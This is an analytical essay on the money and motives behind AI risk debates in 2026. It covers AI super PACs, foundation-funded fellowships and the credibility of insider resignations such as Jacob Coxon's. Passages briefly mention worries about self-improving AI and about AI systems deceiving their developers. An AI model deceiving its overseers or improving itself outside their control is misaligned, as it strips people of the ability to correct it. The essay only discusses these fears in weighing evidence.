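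Huang told Axios (2026) in July that it was "complete nonsense" to think AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. On September 10, the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. He asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Sam Altman had made the same accusation in April with his story about the bomb shelter.

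Fear of hackers can help Nvidia by selling AI and the chips it runs on, whereas fear of extinction may hurt it by leading governments to limit the training of new models. If Huang said only what was good for sales, he would probably dismiss the fear of extinction and encourage people to worry about hackers. He dismissed both fears, which is slight evidence that he means what he says. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also genuinely optimistic about technology.

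Huang does not seem to have changed his opinion for money either, since he was already saying in 2023 that he had never worried about AI. But someone who expected AI to end in disaster would have been less likely to build a company around it. The selection version of the advertising charge therefore has a counterpart for optimists, because the AI boom makes them rich and gives them a larger audience.

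Most of Huang's stated reasons concern the costs of fear:

- In January, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026), he said that pessimism discourages investments that would make AI safer.
- In May, Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, reported his view that apocalyptic warnings can create shortages of critical workers.
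- In July, he argued that an overreaction could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive edge, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). He also asked policymakers not to restrict AI because of scenarios that have not happened.

These harms could all be real even if the danger is too. Only the last point, about scenarios that have not happened, is evidence of how large the danger is, and it is weak evidence because the event could happen only once.

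The argument about competition with China only partly suits Nvidia, too, because someone who feared Chinese AI above all might want to keep advanced chips out of China. In 2025 Huang called American limits on chip sales to China a failure. He argues that they push China to develop its own chips. He may be right, and lifting the limits would also let Nvidia sell more.

Marc Andreessen's reasons in his 2023 essay included competition with China, the value of open models, and past panics about new technologies such as electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. These examples show that fear alone is a poor guide, but they are all technologies that most people now accept. A fairer sample would include asbestos and leaded gasoline, where the warnings were right and the industry's reassurances were wrong. Andreessen argued that open models keep a few large companies from controlling AI. They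 also help the kind of startups his firm invests in.

Andreessen published the essay two years before he began funding a political committee on AI, so the payments cannot have caused his opinion. But his firm already invested in technology, and that stake could have influenced him long before 2023.

### Two political networks and one primary

In the United States, a "super PAC" is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs. The network planned to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose policies that "stifle innovation".

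Leading the Future, the network's lead committee, had very few donors at first. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, lists $50.1 million in contributions between August and December 2025. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, which the filing divides equally between the firm's two founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The remaining $100,000 came from another AI company. By April, the committee's filings showed a second $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

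A rival network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future and supports stricter regulation. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. The table uses figures that the newsletter Citation Needed compiled in *Leading the Future* and *Public First*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million to the parent nonprofit; Amodei and Anthropic staff, $3.2 million to the committees |
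| Direct spending on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| Opposing candidates | $8.2 million | $0.8 million |

Almost all the money Leading the Future spent opposing candidates went against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent $13.2 million for him. The side favoring regulation therefore spent about 60% more, a fact missing from accounts of the race as industry money crushing a regulator. Bores lost in June. He later said that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

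The two networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina, where it put $5.2 million into supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that she lost, as did most of the Republicans the AI committees backed. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent on competitive races had gone to losing candidates.

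Neither network is fully open about its money, and each has a nonprofit arm that does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Public First's parent group said it had raised that amount by the end of June. Anthropic had disclosed giving $20 million of it, but the sources of most of the rest were not public. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and Bot Mutiny reports a watchdog's allegation that this broke disclosure rules.

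Anthropic made its gifts on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because the group can pay its other bills with Anthropic's money and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

Brockman's position is the hardest to explain by his interests alone. In September 2025 he and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the network that critics regard as the main political force for reassurance. On November 30, 2026, he and Altman asked in an essay for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become. He may have changed his mind, but a person could also fear superintelligence and still dislike state legislation. Citation Needed describes the network's chief aim as a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws, and the essay named no role for government. A donation to Leading the Future therefore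 doesn't show that the donor thinks AI is safe.

### The order Trump did not sign in May

In May 2026, President Donald Trump was about to sign an executive order that would have let AI companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies for testing, up to 90 days before release. Some of the executives he had invited to the ceremony were already on their way when he postponed it. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes a last-minute campaign in which David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all called Trump.

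Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his White House job in March, had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose the order. He then told Trump that voluntary testing would work like a license and delay new models, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump gave competition with China as his own reason, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

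Musk and Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in avoiding delays, since both were developing advanced models. But Anthropic and OpenAI were developing them too, and both had indicated that they favored the order, so owning an AI company can't fully explain opposition to it. Musk had also supported SB 1047, a much tougher bill, in 2024, when he already owned an AI company. A critic could reply that the companies' interests differed because testing would have been easier for the leaders, which is the capture charge. Establishing that would require showing how much the tests would have burdened each company, and large differences are less likely because the program was voluntary.

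### The charge that foundations manufacture alarm

Sacks has often accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation, and he calls the groups that warn about AI a "doomer industrial complex". The phrase suggests that rich donors pay institutes, government advisers and reporters to spread a fear that would otherwise be rare. If so, politicians who hear the same warning from a researcher, an aide and a newspaper may think they have three independent sources when one donor has paid for all of them.

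Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology and the media, made a more personal version of this argument in *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* (Techdirt, 2023). She accused Altman of using panic as marketing, but thought the worst offenders were people for whom panic is "their product, their main career, and their source of income". Her examples were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology.

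She is right that such people have an interest. OpenAI could keep selling ChatGPT if nobody feared extinction, but an institute that exists to prevent extinction would soon lose its donors. A cancer charity would also close if everyone stopped believing in cancer, so a group's dependence on a danger is a reason to check its claims but isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary.

Weiss-Blatt also points out that a $10 million donation from Musk launched the Future of Life Institute in 2015. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million. Both men had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI before donating.

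The donor critics mention most is Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up to give away their fortune. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. It has close connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that it was also an early backer of OpenAI, and it has ties to Anthropic, so it has interests on both sides.

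### Fellows in government

Open Philanthropy supported the first 15 people in its own technology policy fellowship, which placed them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks to work on AI or biosecurity. It then became the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs a similar program. Horizon says it aims to bring technical knowledge into government. Its fellows earn $113,000 a year, or $75,000 if they are junior, according to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*.

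Tax filings show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of that. Another $14 million came through two organizations that manage charitable accounts for other people. The filings do not show whose money that was, so those donors are about as hard to identify as the donors to the political networks.

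The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* complains that fellows have sometimes worked on policies that affect the movement's goals, such as limits on selling advanced chips to China. An outside salary for a congressional aide deserves scrutiny whatever the aide believes, because the office gets free labor from someone a donor's program selected. But the complaint shows only an opportunity for influence. It would be stronger with an example of a senator who took a position because of a fellow's advice, or of a fellow who gave advice the program wanted but the fellow did not believe.

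Some grants fund persuasion more openly. Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million over two years for the Center for Responsible Innovation, whose work includes promoting AI as a political issue. Andreessen and Horowitz gave more than 16 times as much to Leading the Future in less than six months. The comparison is rough because Open Philanthropy also funded many other groups, but it does not suggest that only the alarmed side has organized funding.

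### Fellows in newsrooms

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work at news organizations for several months or longer. Good Ventures' *Training for Good* records a grant of $999,000 in September 2023, mostly for the Tarbell Fellowship, as part of an effort to build a community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) records another $150,000 for established journalists to report on AI's current and future harms. Both funders' purposes reflect a belief that AI can cause harm.

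The arrangement caused a dispute in late 2025, which Tani (2025) described in the Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. NBC News had reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. OpenAI complained privately that the story's author was a Tarbell fellow and that one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, was among the groups in the story. NBC added a disclosure.

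Readers should have had that information from the start, but it did not make the story false. Tani reports that OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, said the company was trying to discredit the work instead of answering its findings. He added that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Coefficient Giving also said it had no part in coverage decisions, and people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that the outlets' own editors supervised the fellows.

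Tani thought the fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, including stories that were positive about AI and some that criticized Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But he advised editors to think twice about accepting reporters paid by an organization with a point of view. Semafor had briefly taken a fellow itself and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

The most useful evidence of reporters' independence is whether they criticize their funders or their funders' friends. Tarbell's publication Transformer states in its *Editorial standards and ethics* that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and has no influence on its stories. In October 2026, Transformer writer Hashim attacked Anthropic's draft bill as weak, despite Coefficient Giving's ties to the company. This is some evidence that Transformer is independent of Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of independence from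 the donor's view of AI, because Hashim's complaint was that the bill did too little about catastrophic risk.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* claims that fellows write stories that amplify their donors' concerns. Someone could test this by comparing the fellows' stories with those of other AI reporters at the same organizations. A list of the fellows' stories about AI's dangers would not be enough, because anyone who covers AI full time will write about those dangers, whoever pays them.

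Foundations with other views also pay to influence coverage. Ford Foundation's *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting* records a $525,000 grant to train 1,000 journalists in order to refocus policy discussion on "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". The grant is at least as explicit about the desired coverage as the grants to Tarbell, and that coverage would favor critics who focus on AI's present harms over people who fear extinction.

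AI companies also fund newsrooms. OpenAI and Microsoft put $10 million into a program for local newspapers, half of it in software and credits, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI and Microsoft Put $10 Million Into Local News Fellowship*. The fellows it pays for work mainly on business problems and on introducing AI, so the program does not buy articles about AI. But an editor whose newspaper depends on an AI company's software may be reluctant to offend that company. In July 2026 OpenAI renewed a separate $5 million commitment, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). A reader who distrusts a reporter because of Tarbell's money has reason to ask the same questions about these newsrooms.

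### How money can matter without changing minds

None of these records identifies anyone who became alarmed after receiving a grant. The alarm was spreading well before most of these programs began, and neither the donors nor the AI companies started it.

Funders may still have made the alarm about AI more prominent. Suppose a group of newspapers employs ten AI reporters, two of whom worry about extinction. A foundation then pays for five more, all of whom were worried before they applied. The worried share rises from 20% to 47%, although every reporter is sincere and nobody has changed their mind. Leading the Future can have the same effect when it supports candidates who already agree with it.

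Looking for people whose opinions changed after a payment would miss this effect. As with company heads whom investors select for their views, the effect makes agreement less informative but gives readers no reason to dismiss any one reporter's evidence.

### Skeptics with little to gain

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on the book *AI Snake Oil*, have no evident financial reason to call AI's dangers small. In a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", they argued that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations adopt new technology slowly. They expect that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They have books and a newsletter to promote, but frightening predictions might have sold just as well. They have also criticized AI companies' marketing for years, which they would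 be unlikely to do if they were protecting investments in those companies.

Opponents of such skeptics have to explain their views by something other than money. They may say that academics resent losing prestige to the AI companies, that people who have debunked hype for years cannot stop, or that it is comforting to believe nothing terrible will happen. The mathematician Alan Turing gave the last explanation in 1950, before AI was a field, when he described people who reject the idea of thinking machines because the consequences would be too dreadful. He suspected that intellectuals were especially prone to this, since they take the most pride in human thought.

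People use the same explanations against those who are alarmed about AI. Huang says some chief executives who predict an apocalypse have a "God complex". Weiss-Blatt accuses doomers of consuming too much science fiction and believing that only they and a few "chosen ones" can stop AI. She also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who compared their views to an apocalyptic religion.

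| Motive | What people say about skeptics | What people say about the alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Status | They want to look wiser than the excited crowd, or resent the companies' prestige | They want to be among the few who can save humanity |
| Habit | They have dismissed AI for so long that they can't notice its progress | They have predicted doom for so long that they can't notice when it fails to arrive |
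| Wishful thinking | They want the world to stay as it is | They want their own work to be the most important in history |

Explanations based on status are harder to test than financial ones. A donation has a date, an amount and a recipient, so anyone can check whether it came before or after an opinion. Researchers can also look for parties with similar financial stakes who disagree, as Anthropic and Zuckerberg did over the May order. Status leaves no such record, and almost any position can bring it. A professor who doubts that AI is dangerous may win the respect of other skeptics, and one who publicly changes their mind may get far more attention.

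Wishful thinking is even harder to observe, because outsiders usually infer the wish from the belief it is meant to explain. It also seems a poor explanation for some skeptics' views. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender think AI is already hurting people and that its makers are gaining too much power, which are not comforting beliefs. And it isn't obvious that most people who expect extinction would be sorry to learn they were wrong.

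Habit is the easiest of the three to test. A person who holds an opinion out of habit should keep making errors in the same direction without revising the opinion. Forecasts with dates would show this, as long as the forecaster said in advance what would count as a failure. But the forecasts have to match the person's actual claim. A new model that does well on difficult tests would count against someone who said AI could never pass them, but much less against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is mainly about how quickly people put such models to use. Another year without a catastrophe would refute a prediction of one for that year, but not a claim that the risk was too high.

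## Why some insiders' warnings are believed

Skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor are easier to believe because they have little money at stake, as are some people who warn about AI after giving money up. The best-known recent case is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. In seven posts on X, he wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing toward self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". The first post had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026). Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety research, resigned with a similar warning in May 2024, and his post had about 6 million views.

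The difference in views does not show that Coxon was more credible than Leike. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) offers two other explanations. The first is that Americans had turned against data centers earlier in 2026, so many of them were ready to hear bad news about AI. The second is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. What Coxon knew and what he lost by speaking out are better guides to how much weight his warning deserves.

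### What insiders know

Employees of AI companies can use models the public has never seen and read test results the company has not released. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that, because of this access, it seems reckless not to take such people seriously. They also call the warnings vague and impossible to validate.

An insider's expertise matters as well as their access. Coxon worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He was probably better placed to judge how quickly models were improving than how well Anthropic's safety research was going.

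Insiders' access also helps most with claims about the present. Zeteo reports that Coxon said on CNN that he was afraid of AI making itself more intelligent, not of what current models can do. Someone who has used an unreleased model can describe its abilities, but nobody has used a superintelligent one, so an insider's opinion about extinction is a forecast. It may still rest on better information than other people have.

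There are several reasons to doubt insiders. Most own shares in the company they describe, so they gain if investors believe in AI's power. They may also be loyal to colleagues and too quick to see their employer as the responsible one. Coxon told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that people sometimes had "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help them justify pressing ahead.

Confidentiality is a further problem because employees who have promised to keep a company's secrets can often share their conclusions but not their evidence. It also makes their silence hard to interpret, since silence is reassuring only if they would have spoken up about a danger, and some may have been afraid of losing their shares.

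Finally, people's worries can affect where they choose to work. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and the company has attracted employees with the same worries. If most of its staff fear catastrophe, they may have feared it before they saw any unreleased models. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that more senior employees are generally more concerned. They may be more worried because they know more, but the most senior people include the founders, who were already worried when they started the company. Comparing what employees believed when they joined with what they believe now would help separate these explanations.

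### Costly signals and statements against interest

A costly signal is an act that is informative because it would be too burdensome for someone who did not mean it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree even if students learned nothing useful. If studying is harder for less able people, fewer of them will think a degree is worth the trouble, so having one is evidence of ability.

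An insider's sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere person would not make it. Suppose quitting costs an AI researcher $1 million in pay and shares. A researcher who is horrified by her work would pay $2 million to stop doing it, so she quits. A colleague who isn't worried, but would enjoy the attention, values that attention at $300,000, so he stays. In this case, quitting shows that a researcher is horrified. If the attention were worth $1.5 million to him, perhaps through a book contract and speaking fees, both would quit, and observers could not tell from their resignations which of them was horrified.

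American courts use a related idea. They usually exclude secondhand reports of what an absent person said, but they can make an exception for a statement against interest, which is one so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The speaker does not have to give anything up beforehand, because the harm comes from other people believing the statement.

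An employee who admits that their own team has not solved a problem is more clearly speaking against their own interest than someone with AI shares who gives a general warning about extinction. That warning could raise or lower the value of the shares, so it is not clearly against the shareholder's interest.

Both ideas are tests of sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong. In 2011, some followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping were obviously sincere when they spent their savings on advertising his mistaken prediction that the world would end that year.

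### What each speaker gave up

The best-known warnings from insiders differ a great deal in what they cost.

| Speaker | What they gave up or risked | What they kept or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | A job at Google, at the age of 75 | His wealth and reputation, and more freedom to speak |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | His job at OpenAI, and shares he expected to lose | The shares, after OpenAI changed its policy |
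| Signers of "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | Good relations with current or future employers | Anonymity, for six of the 13 |
| Signers of "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Very little in most cases | Their jobs, and often their employer's approval |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | His job, a career in AI and his Anthropic shares | His OpenAI shares and sudden fame |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Possible trouble with his employer | His job at Anthropic |

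Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. His research on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, later won him a Nobel Prize. He had thought AI with general abilities was decades away but now expected it sooner, and he has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He probably gave up little by leaving. He gave his age as one of his reasons, and he and two of his students had sold their company to Google for $44 million a decade earlier.

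Geoffrey Hinton's warning was persuasive partly because he was admitting that he had been wrong about his own subject. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He also said that Google had acted responsibly, so he did not seem to be acting out of resentment. And since his argument did not depend on company secrets, other scientists could judge it.

Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, took a much larger financial risk. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and suggested in its exit documents that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After Vox reported on the documents in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it would not take back anyone's shares, so he kept his.

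Kokotajlo's refusal is just as informative despite that outcome, because he expected to lose nearly everything when he made it. He was also giving up the money specifically so that he could speak. But warning about AI has since become his career, and he now runs a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about it. His 2024 decision is therefore better evidence of his motives than anything he has published since.

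In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to let employees report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other methods had failed.

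All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously. Anonymity made signing less risky for them and kept readers from checking what they were in a position to know. But it also supported the letter's main complaint, since people who felt free to criticize their employer would have had less reason to hide their names.

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter, had far more signers, and they had far less to lose by signing. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it, so employees of either company who signed were publicly agreeing with their employer. The request was also mild. The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,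 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause".

Signatures from Meta are more informative. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter, taking a position that his chief executive was attacking. On the day the letter came out, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The number of signers grew from 1,134 to more than 1,300 by September, but those who joined late knew that many others had already signed, so their signatures are less informative than the first ones.

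### How much Coxon gave up

Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. If he had stayed two more months, he would presumably have received shares for the four he had already worked. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Mills notes that other researchers who had resigned over safety did so after years of work and had presumably received their shares by then.

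Other accounts describe a shorter stay at Anthropic. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, put it at six weeks, and paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean ten weeks at most. A stay of only six weeks would have left him further from receiving any shares and given him less time to learn how Anthropic handles safety. His nearly three years at OpenAI are the more substantial part of his experience.

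He still owns shares in OpenAI. They could rise if his warning made AI look powerful or damaged Anthropic, and fall if it led to the temporary ban he suggested on improving models. But he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to help one of them.

The most likely hidden benefit to Coxon was fame. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* says he went from obscure researcher to prominent critic "literally overnight". But he could hardly have counted on that. Mrinank Sharma had resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team that February with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about 1 million views. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, so he was also giving up the very high pay he could have earned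 at another AI company.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later. Someone who only wanted to damage the company would probably have left out the first point. Including it makes him more believable, though it also means he is not a witness to any specific wrongdoing there.

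### Hubinger's public agreement

Colleagues had usually stayed silent after earlier resignations, but this time Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied in public within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

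The last of these statements is the strongest evidence. Hubinger runs the research in question, so he knows whether a plan exists, and admitting that there isn't one reflects badly on his own work. His statement also sounded very different from the company's official response, a statement to CBS about "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is a personal judgment, and self-selection is relevant to it. He was already writing about how AI systems might deceive their developers in 2019, before Anthropic existed, so the company's money can't explain why he became worried, but neither can anything he saw there.

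People without his job have given similar numbers. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about this happening because humans lost control of AI, the typical answer was 10%. An outcome with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same outcome from any cause, so these answers are very rough, but they show that such fears are not limited to people with Anthropic shares.

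Other employees supported Coxon. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called his account "broadly accurate". Marks, who said he was writing in a personal capacity, added that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that "nudge" them toward better behavior. Five days after the resignation, Dario Amodei said on CNN that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on.

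Employees risk less by agreeing in this way at Anthropic than they would at most companies. An Nvidia engineer who said in public that AI might kill everyone would be contradicting Jensen Huang, whereas Hubinger was saying something close to what Amodei says. Amodei risked even less with his own remark. As paddo points out, Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis but rejected the remedy, since his essay of the day before had ruled out halting the training of models.

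### The claim that the resignation was orchestrated

David Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Other critics had been making the same claim for several days. In *The Birth of a Panic*, Thorne (2026) asked how an unknown man could set off such a reaction when better-known people had raised the same concerns for years. She quoted the physicist Andrew Côté, who believes nearly every recent moral panic is "a politically funded operation".

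The most specific evidence is that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post appeared, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Some critics also pointed to money from groups that campaign for AI safety and fund fellowships. paddo considers that evidence thinner but adds that nobody had answered it. He attributes the timing to a press embargo, in which a source gives a reporter a story in advance and they agree on when to publish. Anyone who leaves a job with a message to spread might arrange one.

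"Orchestrated" could mean that Coxon planned the publicity or that advocacy groups helped him. The timing supports the first reading, but he could have planned it and still been sincere, since people who believe they have an urgent warning have good reason to tell a newspaper first. The quick reposts are weak evidence for the second, because people who follow AI policy for a living often react within minutes. Such help would explain part of his audience but would not make his claims false.

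The most serious suspicion is that someone persuaded or paid Coxon to resign, or that Anthropic staged the affair to prepare the public for Amodei's call for slower development four days later. The evidence about timing does not help settle this. A staged resignation would have been an odd way to help Anthropic, because Coxon called the company irresponsible when it was about to sell shares to the public, and suggested a temporary ban that Amodei did not want. Messages or payments from before September 8 could still show that the suspicion is true.

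Thorne's general argument is harder to test. Her examples of manufactured hysteria include climate change, COVID and fear of nuclear energy. An account that covers so many alarms, some of them about well-documented dangers, doesn't help anyone tell a manufactured warning from a real one.

### Whether people who stay contradict themselves

Critics ask why Hubinger still works in his industry if he thinks it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky directed the same complaint at the companies' leaders when they signed the July letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." Bolt reported that Sacks made a similar point in September, saying that companies don't need permission to slow down.

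Companies usually answer that if they stopped, less careful competitors would carry on. Employees have a different reason to stay, since leaving would hardly slow even their own company. A safety researcher may also believe that leaving would make things worse. Suppose Hubinger thought his work reduced the chance of human extinction by only a thousandth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives in expectation, which would give him a very good reason to stay.

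This reasoning excuses almost anyone, because nobody can measure a thousandth of a percentage point, and people with well-paid jobs have a strong incentive to believe they are making that much difference. It is also weaker for someone who makes models more capable. Coxon, who did that kind of work, said the belief that "no one else will act responsibly" keeps people at Anthropic going, but he decided it was not a good enough reason for him to stay.

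So staying does not show that an employee is lying, but it makes their warning less informative, because an employee who was not worried would stay too. Even if Hubinger were behaving inconsistently, that would not change the size of the danger.

### Why one resignation is weak evidence

Any large company has a few employees who are unusually anxious, principled or fond of attention. Suppose AI companies employ 3,000 people in relevant jobs, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of quitting in protest even if there is no danger. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody quits is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So there is about a 95% chance that at least one will resign with a frightening statement even though nothing is wrong.

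If only 1 in 1,000 insiders would quit without danger, the expected number of such resignations in a group of 3,000 is three. Fifteen would be hard to explain this way, because the chance of 15 or more is less than one in a million.

Applying the likelihood-ratio rule requires a second assumption. Suppose that employees who could see real danger would be five times as likely to quit, so 15 would be expected to leave. A reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of danger.

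| What the reader learns | Probability if there is no danger | Probability if there is danger | New estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one person resigned | 95% | almost 100% | about 10.5% |
| Exactly three resigned | 22% | 0.02% | below 0.01% |
| Exactly eight resigned | 0.8% | 1.9% | about 21% |
| Exactly 15 resigned | below 0.0001% | 10% | above 99.9% |

Hearing only that someone has resigned should hardly change a reader's mind. The total number of resignations can be much more informative. Under these assumptions, a total of three would be strong evidence of safety, because many more people should have left if the danger were real.

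The extreme figures in the table are not reliable estimates. Resignations are not independent, since one person's departure can encourage friends to follow. Many employees who see danger may also stay, for reasons like Hubinger's or because of their shares. If danger made people no more likely to quit, the number of resignations would not be evidence for or against it. The calculation also gives every resignation equal weight, though a resignation should count for more if the person gave up most of their wealth or published documents.

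Counting real resignations is difficult as well. Tech Brew (2026) reported that at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left publicly within a week that February. But Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and Sharma wrote of several "interconnected crises" besides AI, so neither clearly belongs in a count of people who quit because they feared extinction. In *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*, Manthorpe (2026) observed that people often treat even a quiet departure from an AI company as a signal. Anyone using the number as evidence should decide beforehand which departures to include, and divide by the number of employees, which has grown quickly.

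Support from people who did not resign may therefore be the most unusual feature of the Coxon case. The calculation allows for a few people who would quit regardless. It less easily explains why the head of alignment research, who had no resignation to justify, agreed with one of them and said that his own team had no plan.

### Sincere insiders can still be wrong

In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic reported the results of August surveys of its employees and of American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. This suggests that belief in very powerful AI is common inside the company, not just something executives tell investors. The evidence would be stronger if an outside pollster had run the staff survey. The question was also about AI's power, so the result does not show how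 many of the staff expect a catastrophe.

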